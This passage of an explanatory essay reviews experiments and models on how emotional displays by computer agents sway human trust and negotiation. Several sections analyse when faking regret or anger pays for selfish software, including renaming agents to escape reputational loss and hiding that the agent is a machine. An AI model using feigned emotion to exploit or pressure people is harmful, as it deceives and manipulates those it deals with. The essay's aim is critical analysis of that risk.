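Bayes' rule can quantify this inference. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A player thinks a new partner is equally likely to be prosocial, caring about both players' payoffs, or selfish. Prosocial partners defect with probability 0.3 and selfish ones with probability 0.7. After exploiting someone, prosocial partners show regret with probability 0.8 and selfish ones with probability 0.2. After seeing what the partner does, the player multiplies the initial probability of each type by the probability that a partner of that type would act that way, then divides each product by the sum of the two products.

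| What the player sees | Prosocial | Selfish | Belief that the partner is prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The partner exploits the player | 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.30 |
| The partner then shows regret | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 | 0.12 ÷ 0.19 = 0.63 |

Exploitation alone lowers the belief from 0.50 to 0.30, but regret raises it to 0.63, leaving the partner with a better reputation than it had before it exploited anyone. The player's estimate that the partner will cooperate next time rises from 42 to 55 percent. A selfish program can gain this advantage without giving anything up by displaying regret every time it exploits someone.

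The gain is even larger if the player treats a missing display as evidence. The player's belief would then fall to about 0.10 if the deceiver exploited them and showed no regret, compared with 0.63 if the deceiver showed regret.

Displaying regret after exploitation also works repeatedly on this player. A second exploitation followed by regret raises the belief that the partner is prosocial to 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.83. Each defection is 2.3 times as likely from a selfish partner, but each display of regret is four times as likely from a prosocial one, so the two together always strengthen the belief. No sensible person would reason like this for long. The mistake is the 0.2 probability that a selfish partner shows regret, which describes selfish partners in general and not a program built to look sorry. A player who suspected faking would raise that figure until regret had little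 effect on the belief.

### The Bayesian model of Terada and colleagues

*A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (Terada, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two types with a continuous scale. It describes a partner by an angle θ, its social value orientation, which is the weight it gives to the other player's payoff relative to its own. The weight on its own payoff is cos θ and the weight on the other's is sin θ. At 0° the partner cares only about itself, and at 45° it cares about both players equally. Between 0° and −90° it likes to see the other player lose.

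The observer's task is to estimate θ. The model first works out how much a partner with a given angle values each outcome *o*:

*U*(*o*, θ) = cos θ × (partner's payoff) + sin θ × (observer's payoff)

It then converts the four utilities into positive numbers that add up to one, using a softmax function:

*V*(*o*, θ) = exp(κ*U*(*o*, θ)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(κ*U*(*j*, θ))

The sum runs over all four outcomes, and κ sets how sharply the partner distinguishes between them. Each outcome label lists the partner's move first, so DC means the partner defected while the observer cooperated. The table below applies the formulas to the payoffs given earlier, with κ set to 1 for illustration.

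| Outcome | *U* at 0° | *V* at 0° | *U* at 45° | *V* at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, both cooperate | 5 | 0.117 | 7.07 | 0.489 |
| CD, observer exploits partner | 2 | 0.006 | 6.36 | 0.241 |
| DC, partner exploits observer | 7 | 0.862 | 6.36 | 0.241 |
| DD, both defect | 3 | 0.016 | 4.24 | 0.029 |

The decision likelihood is the probability that a partner with angle θ makes a given move. Terada and colleagues get it by adding up the values of the outcomes that the move could lead to:

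*P*(C | θ) = *V*(CC, θ) + *V*(CD, θ)

*P*(D | θ) = *V*(DC, θ) + *V*(DD, θ)

In the example, a partner at 45° cooperates with probability 0.73 and one at 0° with probability 0.12. A single defection is therefore strong evidence of selfishness.

The emotion likelihood depends on how satisfied the partner is with what happened. Satisfaction *S* compares the value of the actual outcome with that of the partner's favourite outcome, and dissatisfaction *D* is the remainder:

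*S*(*o*, θ) = *V*(*o*, θ) ÷ max *V*(θ)

*D*(*o*, θ) = 1 − *S*(*o*, θ)

The model maps these directly onto displays:

- After mutual cooperation (CC), the partner shows joy with probability *S* and regret with probability *D*.
- After exploiting the observer (DC), it also shows joy with probability *S* and regret with probability *D*.
- After the observer exploits it (CD), it shows anger with probability *D*.
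- After mutual defection (DD), it shows a neutral face with probability *D*.

This step uses a very simple form of appraisal theory, since each display depends only on the outcome and how well it serves the partner's goals.

Finally, the observer combines the two likelihoods with a prior belief, *p*(θ), which can include the partner's reputation:

*p*(θ | emotion, decision, outcome) ∝ *P*(decision | θ)^α × *P*(emotion | θ, outcome)^β × *p*(θ)^γ

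The exponents α, β and γ set how much weight the observer gives to the partner's choices, its displays and its reputation. Terada and colleagues set all three to 1. To predict the partner's next move, the observer averages the probability of cooperation over all possible angles, weighted by how plausible each now is:

*P*(C) = ∫ *P*(C | θ) *p*(θ | emotion, decision, outcome) dθ

An observer who followed these formulas exactly would be even easier to fool than the player in the two-type example. With the payoffs in the table, exploitation is the favourite outcome of every partner between 0° and about 34°, so both the partner's dissatisfaction after exploiting someone and its probability of showing regret are zero. After a single display of regret, the observer would therefore rule out all of these partners. The model assumes that every display follows from the sender's real preferences, so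 it cannot represent a selfish partner that fakes its displays.

### The test on 711 participants

*Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 711 people recruited online played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for points that counted towards a $30 lottery. Each participant read that the counterpart had a negative, unknown or positive reputation, supposedly based on questionnaires. The counterpart was a script that played either an extortion strategy or a generous one. Its virtual face either stayed neutral throughout or followed one of two emotion policies. Under the cooperative policy, it showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. The competitive policy swapped these two expressions. Under both policies, it showed anger when the participant exploited it. Participants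 rated the counterpart before and after the game, from −50 (likely to compete) to 50 (likely to cooperate).

The counterpart's actions mattered far more than its facial expressions. For the final ratings, effect sizes (partial eta squared) were 0.185 for strategy, 0.067 for initial reputation and 0.018 for emotion. For cooperation, they were 0.183, 0.016 and 0.015. Participants still cooperated more with counterparts that displayed cooperative emotions than with those that displayed neutral or competitive ones. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues found a similar split in their prisoner's dilemma data, where a partner's expressions strongly affected how players said they felt and its past decisions strongly affected what they chose.

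De Melo and colleagues also report that extortionists with a good reputation kept it if they displayed cooperative emotions, and that generous counterparts with a bad reputation needed cooperative displays to recover. A deceiver would want the first pattern, but in de Melo and Terada's 2020 experiment an extortionist's displays did not change how much people cooperated. Both patterns are weak evidence for a claim about social norms because they depend on which of 18 groups, with about 40 people each, had average ratings significantly different from zero.

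Terada and colleagues fed each participant's game into their model round by round. They centred the prior on 0° for a negative reputation, 22.5° for an unknown one and 45° for a positive one, and took the most probable angle after each round as the model's estimate. One participant started with a negative view of a generous counterpart that displayed cooperative emotions. Two rounds of mutual cooperation and joy made the estimate more prosocial, but the counterpart's anger at being exploited in round 3 partly reversed this change. In round 4 the counterpart exploited the participant and showed regret, and the estimate recovered. By round 20 it was 41°, with a 0.686 probability of cooperation. Across the experiment, the model's estimates were also more prosocial for extortionists when they displayed cooperative emotions.

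The estimated angles correlated with participants' final reputation ratings at *r* = 0.36, and the model's predicted probability of cooperation correlated at *r* = 0.42 with the cooperation that participants expected in the last round. Squaring these correlations shows that the model accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in the ratings and 18 percent of the variation in the expectations. Some of the rest is presumably noise, since each participant gave a single rating. Terada and colleagues also suggest that people differ in how much weight they give to actions, displays and reputation, whereas the model uses the same weights for everyone. They derived the emotion likelihoods from theory and did not check them against what people feel or express.

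The test also provides little evidence about emotion specifically. The model used the counterpart's choices and initial reputation as well as its facial expressions. Choices had by far the largest effect on the ratings, and the predictions clustered by strategy. A version of the model that ignored faces might have done almost as well, but Terada and colleagues do not report one.

De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision-Making*, trained three models on the judgments of 405 people about imagined games. The models learned probabilities from these data rather than deriving them from payoffs. The model given only the outcome of the round was 62 percent accurate at predicting whether people expected cooperation, a score it reached by always predicting that they did not. Adding the agent's emotional display raised accuracy to 70 percent.

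Adding perceived appraisals to the display did not improve accuracy. They helped only when the display was missing or unfamiliar. On the separate data in which characters typed their appraisals, the appraisal model scored 67 percent, compared with 57 percent for the other two models. When the researchers removed every case of joy after exploitation from the training data, the model without appraisals had no basis for predicting those cases. The appraisal model correctly leaned towards defection, because it had learned from other cases what joy implies about the sender's goals, but it still did no better there than a model that always predicted defection.

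### When people know that they face an algorithm

Participants in several of these studies had reason to think a person was behind the face. People who know they are playing against software may not think about its goals, in which case reverse appraisal does not begin. Brain-imaging studies give some support to this, since areas associated with thinking about other minds tend to be more active when people play economic games against humans than against computers.

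Psychologists disagree about whether people treat a machine that shows social cues as they would treat a person. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argue in their "computers as social actors" theory that people do this automatically. Jim Blascovich and colleagues predict that a character has more influence the more strongly people believe there is a mind behind it. De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2013) compared these predictions in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*. They told some participants that a virtual character was a computer program and others that it was an avatar controlled by another participant. A program controlled the character in every case.

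In the first experiment, 84 students played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and saw their partners display both joy and regret. When partners were described as avatars, students cooperated in 73 percent of rounds if the displays were cooperative and 55 percent if they were competitive. When partners were described as programs, the figures were 64 and 54 percent, which did not differ significantly.

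The second experiment had 72 people negotiate the price, warranty and service contract of a batch of phones. Sellers lowered their demands over six rounds by an average of 287 points against an angry avatar and 102 points against a neutral one. When they were told they were facing a program, they lowered their demands by 167 points if it was angry and 157 if it was neutral, so anger made almost no difference.

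De Melo and colleagues conclude that displays have stronger effects when people believe that a human controls them. However, they tested avatars and programs separately, and a significant result for one but not the other does not establish that the effects differ. A rough calculation from their published means and test statistics puts the difference between the effects at 8 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma, with a standard error of about 12, so it could easily be chance. In the negotiation, the difference is about 176 points, with a standard error of about 74. The evidence that knowing an algorithm controls a display weakens its effect is therefore decent for anger in bargaining but poor for joy and regret in the prisoner's dilemma.

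The effect persisted in a larger study, *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues, 2018). Online, 281 people played three rounds against each of 18 counterparts, half of them avatars and half declared to be algorithms. The software made each participant's first two choices so that everyone saw the relevant displays, and participants made the third choice themselves. They cooperated most with counterparts that displayed cooperative emotions, less with neutral ones and least with competitive ones. De Melo and colleagues present this as a result about computer agents, though their published test may pool algorithms and avatars. Each participant also saw all three kinds of display in quick succession, which makes the differences more noticeable than in a single encounter.

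People still cooperated more with agents labeled as avatars than with those labeled as algorithms when the displays were cooperative or neutral, but they cooperated equally little with both when the displays were competitive. People seem to discount friendly displays from software but not hostile ones. An agent that displays regret while planning to exploit its targets would therefore do better if they believed it was a person, which gives its principal a reason to hide that it is a machine.

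Terada and Takeuchi's robot drew higher offers even though most of the students knew a program controlled it. The students may have inferred how it evaluated their offers without believing it had a mind. All of these studies predate the spread of conversational language models. People who talk to software every day may now be quicker to infer its goals from its emotional displays, or they may have learned to discount those displays.

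## When a false display is believed

A program can display regret without giving anything up or committing itself to anything. Game theorists call such a signal cheap talk, and a careful observer should give it little weight when the sender gains from being believed. Yet people often act on emotional displays even when they know the sender may well be lying.

### Faces and doubtful claims

Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe several of their own experiments on this in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*. In one, participants played an explorer on the run, and a scout told them in a short video which direction the enemy was coming from. They knew there was a 75 percent chance that the scout was a traitor told to lie, and they earned 50 cents for correctly judging whether she was a traitor. A quarter of them believed a scout with a neutral face, and 39 percent believed one who looked afraid.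 At those odds, it made sense to believe the frightened scout only if they thought a loyal scout was more than three times as likely as a traitor to look afraid.

A fearful face did not make every claim more believable. When a merchant claimed that there was no stolen gold in a cart, 27 percent believed a fearful face and 22 percent a neutral one, not a significant difference. In another game, participants gave about 17 fish, worth a cent each, to a player who looked sad as she claimed to have lost her catch, and about 11 to one with a neutral face. Once the experimenter confirmed the loss, the sad face made no difference. The sad face had apparently worked by making the claim credible, since an effect of sympathy alone should have continued after the loss was confirmed. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* reports a similar pattern for anger, which drew higher offers when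 it came with a demand for 70 percent of a sum, but not with a demand for half.

In these experiments, the researchers trained an actress to produce the sender's expressions. She had not actually lost any fish or seen an enemy. The results are good evidence that people treat a facial expression as support for a doubtful claim, but they are not evidence that such expressions are reliable.

### Why human displays might deserve trust

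One possible reason is that people cannot fully control their faces. Emotion Researcher's *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* describes an influential view that traces of a suppressed emotion "leak" into the expression. *Genuine versus Deceptive Emotional Displays* (2011) calls human displays translucent, meaning that they match real emotions well but imperfectly, and offers an evolutionary explanation. Children depend for years on relatives who can read their emotions, and natural selection acts most strongly on traits that matter early in life. Adults may therefore still have readable faces, even though hiding their emotions better would sometimes benefit them.

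The evidence that smiles predict cooperation because they are hard to fake is mixed. Reed and DeScioli describe a prisoner's dilemma in which players could talk before choosing, and those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. This was true of both felt smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes, and contrived ones. If contrived smiles also predict cooperation, the difficulty of faking a smile cannot be the whole explanation. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people are also poor at spotting cheats from their faces.

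Signalling theory offers a second reason, which is that a signal can be honest if it costs dishonest senders more. Let *V* be the gain from being believed, *c*ₕ the cost of the signal to an honest sender and *c*ₐ its cost to a dishonest one. Only honest senders have a reason to send the signal if:

*c*ₕ < *V* < *c*ₐ

Many biologists took this to mean that honest signals must be wasteful, an idea known as the handicap principle. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* uses a mathematical model to show that honest signals can be free, or even benefit the sender, and still be stable, because stability depends on the trade-off a cheat would face. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes an experiment that tested the two accounts on human participants. The prediction was that receivers would be unable to tell good senders from bad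 ones if both faced the same trade-off.

In the used camera example, an agent whose lowest acceptable price is $85 gives up nothing by refusing $80, while an agent whose lowest price is $60 gives up $20 if the buyer then leaves. A refusal is therefore evidence of a higher limit. But either agent can write that the offer is upsetting without giving anything up, so the message adds no information unless something else keeps agents from sending it falsely.

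The economist Robert Frank proposed a third reason, building on Thomas Schelling's work on commitment. Schelling pointed out that people can gain by limiting their own freedom, like a general who burns the bridges behind his army so that the enemy knows he cannot retreat. Reed and DeScioli apply this to a house seller who is too furious to negotiate. Buyers know that a calm seller would accept a low offer rather than lose the sale, but an enraged one might walk away.

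Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of a person who blushes when lying. The blush is embarrassing when it exposes a lie, but people will trust a known blusher with deals they would not offer to others. More generally, guilt can hold people to a promise when breaking it would benefit them, and anger can make them carry out a threat that hurts them too. Displaying these emotions lets others know that the person is bound in this way. Collins explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that the argument requires displays to be hard to fake, because observers would stop relying on an emotion that anyone could copy.

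*Emotions as strategic signals* criticises Frank's theory for depending on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation, which holds that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with people who share that disposition. A standard objection to this idea is that a player still does better by defecting once the other player has decided to cooperate. A selfish player would therefore do best to appear to have the disposition without having it.

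The last reason is reputation, which can keep displays honest even if they are easy to control and take no resources to produce. A sender who will meet the target again, or whose targets talk to each other, risks losing future business by faking.

### What changes when the sender is software

A virtual character's false smile looks different from its real one only if a designer made it so. A program has no involuntary facial expressions to reveal the deception, and it had no childhood in which its survival depended on others reading its emotions.

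The effort behind a display doesn't guarantee that it is sincere either, because a program needs about as much computation to write an insincere apology as a sincere one. An action that requires the agent to give something up can still be informative, as the refused offer shows, but the observer is then learning from the action rather than the display.

Frank's account fares slightly better, since a program can be bound more firmly than any person. An agent that must reject every offer below $85 will do so even if its principal might later regret it. But the designer chooses this rule and the angry message separately, and can attach the same message to an agent that would accept $60. De Melo and Terada similarly paired the same facial expressions with extortionate and generous strategies in their experiments. Frank's argument depends on a link between the display and the commitment, and software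 doesn't create this link automatically.

Reputation can discourage false displays by software, but only if it attaches to something that is hard to replace. A person who cheats the neighbours would have to move away to escape the consequences, whereas a shop can retire a selling agent called Anna and launch the same program an hour later as Ben. Renaming does not help if buyers blame the shop. In that case, running many copies makes exposure more damaging, because one false display discredits them all.

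People learn to read emotional displays mainly from other people, whose displays are at least somewhat reliable. This habit makes them more likely to believe a program that imitates those displays, even though most of the constraints that make human displays reliable don't apply to the program.

### When faking pays

Let *d* be the chance that the target detects a false display, *g* the sender's gain if the target believes it, and *L* the sender's loss if the target detects it. If those are the only two outcomes, faking pays on average when:

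(1 − *d*)*g* > *dL*

Solving for *d* gives a threshold:

*d* < *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*)

If a false display gains the sender 2 points when believed and loses it 8 when detected, the threshold detection rate is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 0.2. A sender that expects to be detected less often than that does better by faking. At a detection rate of 0.1, for instance, each false display gains the sender an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 point.

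The loss includes future business, so a shop can reduce it by renaming its agent. Suppose a shop can avoid the loss of 8 by relaunching the agent under a new name at a cost of 0.5. The threshold rises to 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8, so faking is profitable even if buyers detect most of it.

In practice there is a third outcome, in which the target neither believes the display nor penalises the sender. If *b* is the chance that the target believes the display, the sender gains on average by faking when *bg* > *dL*. General scepticism lowers *b* and can make faking pointless, but if nobody ever imposes a loss, the sender loses nothing by continuing to try.

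Gratch likewise holds that emotional displays can remain credible only if deceivers lose more than they gain. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models a population in which the loss comes entirely from punishment. The agents have no memory and no interest in honesty, but they punish any agent that deceives them. Signals become reliable if the punishment is harsh enough, while some deception persists under milder punishment.

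### A more suspicious observer

The player in the earlier regret example raised their belief that a partner was prosocial from 0.30 to 0.63 when it showed regret after exploiting them. That player assumed that only 20 percent of selfish partners would show regret. Now suppose the player thinks that a share *f* of selfish partners always fake it, and the others show it with probability 0.2 as before. The chance of seeing regret from a selfish partner becomes:

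*P*(regret | selfish) = *f* + 0.2(1 − *f*) = 0.2 + 0.8*f*

For a prosocial partner the chance is still 0.8. After an exploitation and a display of regret, the player's belief is:

*P*(prosocial | regret) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8*f*))

The table gives this belief for several values of *f*, along with the belief if the partner shows no regret.

| Share of selfish partners that fake, *f* | Chance of regret from a selfish partner | Belief after regret | Belief after no regret |
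|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

When half of selfish partners fake regret, the display raises the belief that a partner is prosocial only from 0.30 to 0.36. When three-quarters fake it, selfish and prosocial partners are equally likely to show regret, so the display carries no information. Above that share, showing regret lowers the belief, and if every selfish partner fakes it, any partner who shows no regret must be prosocial.

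Suspicion also stops the trick from working repeatedly. The trusting player's belief that the partner was prosocial rose each time the partner exploited them and showed regret, but with *f* at 0.5 it falls. Fakers show regret every time, so the chance that a selfish partner shows it after both of two exploitations is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.52, compared with 0.8² = 0.64 for a prosocial partner. The chance of two exploitations in a row is 0.7² = 0.49 for a selfish partner and 0.3² = 0.09 for a prosocial one. Since the two types started out equally likely, the belief after the second display of regret is (0.09 × 0.64) ÷ (0.09 × 0.64 + 0.49 × 0.52), or 0.18. The same calculation for three rounds gives 0.07. The belief falls because prosocial partners rarely exploit anyone repeatedly and don't always show regret when they do.

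If faking regret has no downside, selfish partners have a reason to do it whenever showing regret leaves them with a better reputation than showing none. In this example that is true until *f* reaches 0.75, so faking should spread to that point and stop. Honest partners then lose as well, because their regret, which used to repair most of the damage from a mistaken defection, no longer repairs any of it.

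All this assumes that the player knows *f*. People who have mostly dealt with other people will probably underestimate *f* when they first meet software built to look sorry, so deceivers gain the most from false displays while such displays are still rare.

### Faking in a population with reputations

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues studied how false displays spread when agents also judge each other by reputation. They simulated 50 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs one point and gives the other player five. An agent follows one of four strategies:

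- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Discriminate, which means cooperating only with agents that have a good reputation.
- Do the opposite, cooperating only with agents that have a bad reputation.

Each agent also has a cooperative or a competitive emotional profile, which works like the emotion policies in the experiment with 711 people. Agents tend to copy the strategy and profile of others that earn more, and sometimes change theirs at random. Agents give up no earnings to have either profile, so an agent that always defects can have the cooperative profile.

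The researchers compared two social norms for assigning reputations. Under image scoring, cooperation earns a good reputation and defection a bad one. The emotion-based norm, which they adapted from people's judgments in an earlier experiment, works the same way, except that an agent with a good reputation keeps it after defecting if it has the cooperative profile. An agent with a bad reputation can regain a good one only by cooperating. Observers apply the emotion-based norm to an act with probability γ and otherwise use image scoring.

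Agents sometimes failed to act as their strategy required, misread a partner's reputation, or assigned the wrong reputation after an interaction. In the main simulations, each kind of mistake occurred on average once every 500 interactions.

Image scoring produced little cooperation under these conditions, because a single mistake could ruin a good agent's reputation. It also penalised discriminators for defecting against bad agents. Under the emotion-based norm, agents were forgiven for both, and cooperation rose as γ increased. Discriminators and cooperative profiles became more common, and unconditional defectors rarer. But cooperation fell sharply once γ passed about 0.95. At γ = 1, defectors took over the population, and reputations and emotional profiles were meaningless.

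A defector with a good reputation and a cooperative profile loses its reputation only when observers ignore its emotions. Leaving errors aside, this takes an average of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) defections, where γ is the probability that observers consider emotions. The average is 2 defections when γ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 20 when it is 0.95. If γ is 1, the defector never loses its reputation.

Agents in the model cannot recognise a false display. They punish defectors who feign cooperative emotions only when they disregard the emotion and judge the action alone. Because observers sometimes do this, a population can sustain cooperation even if its members are poor at detecting lies. Gratch, a co-author of the model, therefore overstates the agents' abilities when he writes in his essay that such defectors "were identified and punished over time".

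The advantage of the emotion-based norm was greatest when mistakes happened about once in 50 interactions, and it shrank when they happened once in five. Adding emotions brought no benefit under stern judging, a stricter norm in which the judgment of an action also depends on who received it, because stern judging already works well despite errors. The model assumes that reputations spread instantly and that everyone shares the same γ.

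Correia da Fonseca and colleagues think such widespread faking is improbable among people, partly because emotional expressions may be harder to fake than words. That reason does not apply to software agents, for which a false display is no harder to produce than a true one.

### When the target keeps an emotional tally

Emotions can also make an agent easier to deceive. Sadedin, Duéñez-Guzmán and Leibo (2023), in *Emotions and courtship help bonded pairs cooperate*, simulated 500 agents that formed pairs and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each partner earned 3 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 points and its partner lost 1. The agents used emotional bookkeeping, which means they based decisions on a running emotional state towards a partner instead of a memory of each event. Separate states determined whether an agent stayed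 with its partner, cooperated, deceived it, or continued a trial period called courtship.

In the model, an agent that defected could give up some payoff to make its partner perceive cooperation. The agent misrepresents its move without faking an emotion. The model is still relevant to false displays because the partner's feelings respond to a false signal, much as a player's trust might respond to feigned regret.

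A simplified version of the update rule shows the danger. After each round, an agent adjusts its emotional state *s* by an amount *G* that depends on the outcome it perceived, and the state then drifts back towards a baseline. With a baseline of zero and a decay rate *v*:

new *s* = (1 − *v*)(*s* + 2*G*)

The agent cooperates with probability *s* + 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1. This example uses invented values of 0.1 for *v*, 0.1 for *G* after apparent mutual cooperation, and −0.3 for *G* after a betrayal. If *s* starts at zero, one open betrayal lowers it to −0.54, and the agent stops cooperating. One disguised betrayal instead raises *s* to 0.18, and the agent cooperates 68 percent of the time. After four disguised betrayals in a row, it is certain to cooperate. If it then detects a fifth, the earlier rise in *s* almost offsets the drop, and it still cooperates about half the time.

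Without deceit, emotional bookkeeping made cooperation more resistant to random mistakes, and courtship helped further. When agents lost little or nothing by deceiving, deceit destroyed cooperation under most conditions. Emotional bookkeeping often made matters worse, probably because a running tally averages out random errors but not a deceiver's false signals, which all err in the same direction.

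Courtship offered partial protection. Agents could interact and update their feelings before any payoffs were at stake, and could leave without a separation penalty. Together, courtship and emotional bookkeeping restored cooperation when deceit carried a large penalty. Even the largest penalty tested, 1.6 points, left a successful deceiver with 3.4 points for the round, compared with 3 for cooperating, so cooperation could recover while deceit still brought an immediate gain. Sadedin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cooperation generally persists only where deceit is unfeasible or extremely heavily penalized. Software that produces emotional displays can usually deceive without such a penalty.

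### Displays that do not match conduct

A target can also compare an agent's displays with its actions. In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, De Melo and colleagues, 2011), 88 people negotiated with computer agents over how to divide 12 coins. Some agents had no face or a neutral one, some always smiled or always looked angry, and some smiled at good offers and frowned at bad ones. After every three negotiations, participants chose one of the three agents as their partner in a trust game. The three agents had followed the same strategy and differed only in their displays.

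The table gives the share of choices that went to smiling agents minus the share that went to angry ones.

| Agent's strategy | How it bargained | Smiling minus angry |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Made better offers when the participant did | +0.25 |
| Conceder | Began with tiny offers and conceded at a fixed rate | −0.125 |
| Nash | Offered the same balanced split every time | −0.153 |
| Selfish | Offered one low-value coin every time | −0.25 |

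People preferred a smiling partner when the agent had reciprocated and an angry one when it had been selfish. Antos and colleagues conclude that people trust agents more when their displays match their actions. But only the results for tit-for-tat and selfish agents were statistically significant, and participants may just have been irritated by a selfish agent that smiled. The displays had no effect on how much participants entrusted to the partner they chose.

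A deceiver's loss *L* in the payoff condition includes the loss of a future partner. Smiling did help the selfish agent keep people negotiating for about two more rounds on average, perhaps because they took the smile as a sign that it wanted to cooperate. But neither smiles nor anger changed how much people conceded. The researchers suggest that the agents' strategies were so predictable that their faces added no useful information.

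Every offer the selfish agent made revealed its selfishness. A target has much less evidence to check when an agent apologises after a first betrayal, or when a seller claims that an offer is below a limit only the seller knows.

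## Anger as pressure in bargaining

Anger at an offer suggests that the offer falls well short of the sender's limit and that the sender may break off the talks. A target who wants the deal may then concede to avoid losing it. Negotiation researchers call it "tracking" when one side infers the other's limit from its behaviour.

### How one angry reply raises an offer

Suppose a shop will sell a camera for $60 or more, and the camera is worth $100 to the buyer. The buyer thinks the shop's minimum price is either $60, with probability 0.7, or $80, with probability 0.3 (both probabilities are invented). Shops with either minimum routinely refuse a first offer of $60. The buyer then makes one final offer, which the shop accepts if it is at least the minimum.

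A final offer of $80 is certain to succeed and gains the buyer $20. A final offer of $60 gains $40 but succeeds only if the limit is $60. If *p* is the probability that the limit is $60, repeating the $60 offer is better when:

40*p* > 20, or *p* > 0.5

At 0.7 the expected gain from repeating the offer is $28, so the buyer would stay at $60.

Now the selling agent refuses angrily. The buyer thinks that sellers with an $80 limit refuse $60 angrily 80 percent of the time, and sellers with a $60 limit 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule:

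*p* = (0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.21 ÷ 0.45 = 0.47

The expected gain from repeating the $60 offer is now $18.67, so the buyer offers $80 and the shop earns an extra $20. A calm refusal would have raised *p* to 0.89. The angry reply only had to make the buyer worry more about losing the camera than about overpaying, so it worked even though the buyer still thinks there is a 47 percent chance that the limit is $60.

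If the shop's limit really is $80, the same reply is accurate. Without the anger, the buyer would repeat the $60 offer and the sale would fail, although both sides could have agreed on $80. The buyer therefore gains $20 by responding to the anger when it reflects the shop's real limit, and loses $20 when it misrepresents that limit.

Bluffing also hurts honest sellers. If more than about 34 percent of sellers with a $60 limit refuse angrily, *p* stays above 0.5 after an angry reply and the buyer repeats the $60 offer. A seller whose limit is $80 then loses the sale.

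### The founding experiments with people

An angry opponent might also make people angry and stubborn. *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) tested which response is stronger. Students in Amsterdam sold a batch of mobile phones to a buyer over six rounds, negotiating the price, warranty and service contract. They believed the buyer was another student, but it was a program making a fixed series of offers. After every second round, they read the buyer's supposed intentions, with a remark such as "This offer makes me really angry". The researchers had told the students that the buyer did not know these remarks were being shared, so the students had little reason to suspect an act.

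*Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) reports a first experiment in which 128 students acted as sellers. Out of a possible 760 points, they conceded 210 to an angry buyer, 173 to one that expressed no emotion and 122 to a happy one. Judging by the published test statistics, the buyer's emotion accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in average demands. Students who faced an angry buyer became angrier themselves but still conceded more, so in this setting what they inferred from the buyer's anger affected their concessions more than their own anger did.

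The second experiment, with 103 students, varied how much the buyer conceded and asked the students to estimate the buyer's limit on a scale from 1 (low) to 15 (high). When the buyer conceded little, students put an angry buyer's limit at 8.98 and a happy buyer's at 7.17, and they conceded 240 points to the angry buyer and 73 to the happy one. When the buyer conceded a lot, they conceded 208 and 166 points, which was not a significant difference. People apparently stop paying attention to an opponent's mood once a good deal looks likely.

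Among students whose buyer conceded little, taking the estimated limit into account reduced the effect of emotion on concessions by about 40 percent, so tracking explains a good part of the effect but not all. The students were also wrong to infer that the program's limit differed with its emotion. For a given rate of concession, the program made the same offers and applied the same rule for accepting demands whether it expressed anger or happiness.

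In the third experiment, 77 students saw both the buyer's private remarks and messages the buyer knowingly sent them. The table shows their average demands; lower is better for the buyer.

| | Buyer sends happy messages | Buyer sends angry messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is privately happy** | 541 | 522 |
| **Buyer is privately angry** | 465 | 532 |

A privately happy buyer gained only 19 points by sending angry messages. The most successful buyer was privately angry but sent friendly messages. Van Kleef proposes that angry messages frightened students and distracted them from the private remarks. Students who received angry messages did report more fear. He also considers whether students dismissed a happy buyer's anger as a ploy, but points out that this would not explain why a truly angry buyer did worse with angry messages than with friendly ones.

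The third experiment is the closest of the three to an expressive agent's situation, because the buyer addressed these messages to the target, as an agent does with its displays. It also gives the least support to anger as a tactic.

### Computer agents that show anger

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011), in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, repeated the phone negotiation with 150 business-school students who knew they were facing a computer. The agent made the same six offers to everyone. After the student's offers in rounds 1, 3 and 5, it showed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in a typed sentence or on an animated face. They measured each student's concession as the drop in demand from the first round to the last. The table gives the averages in points.

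| | Happy agent | No emotion | Angry agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 44 | 111 | 180 |
| Face | 55 | 91 | 128 |
| Text and face combined | 48 | 100 | 151 |

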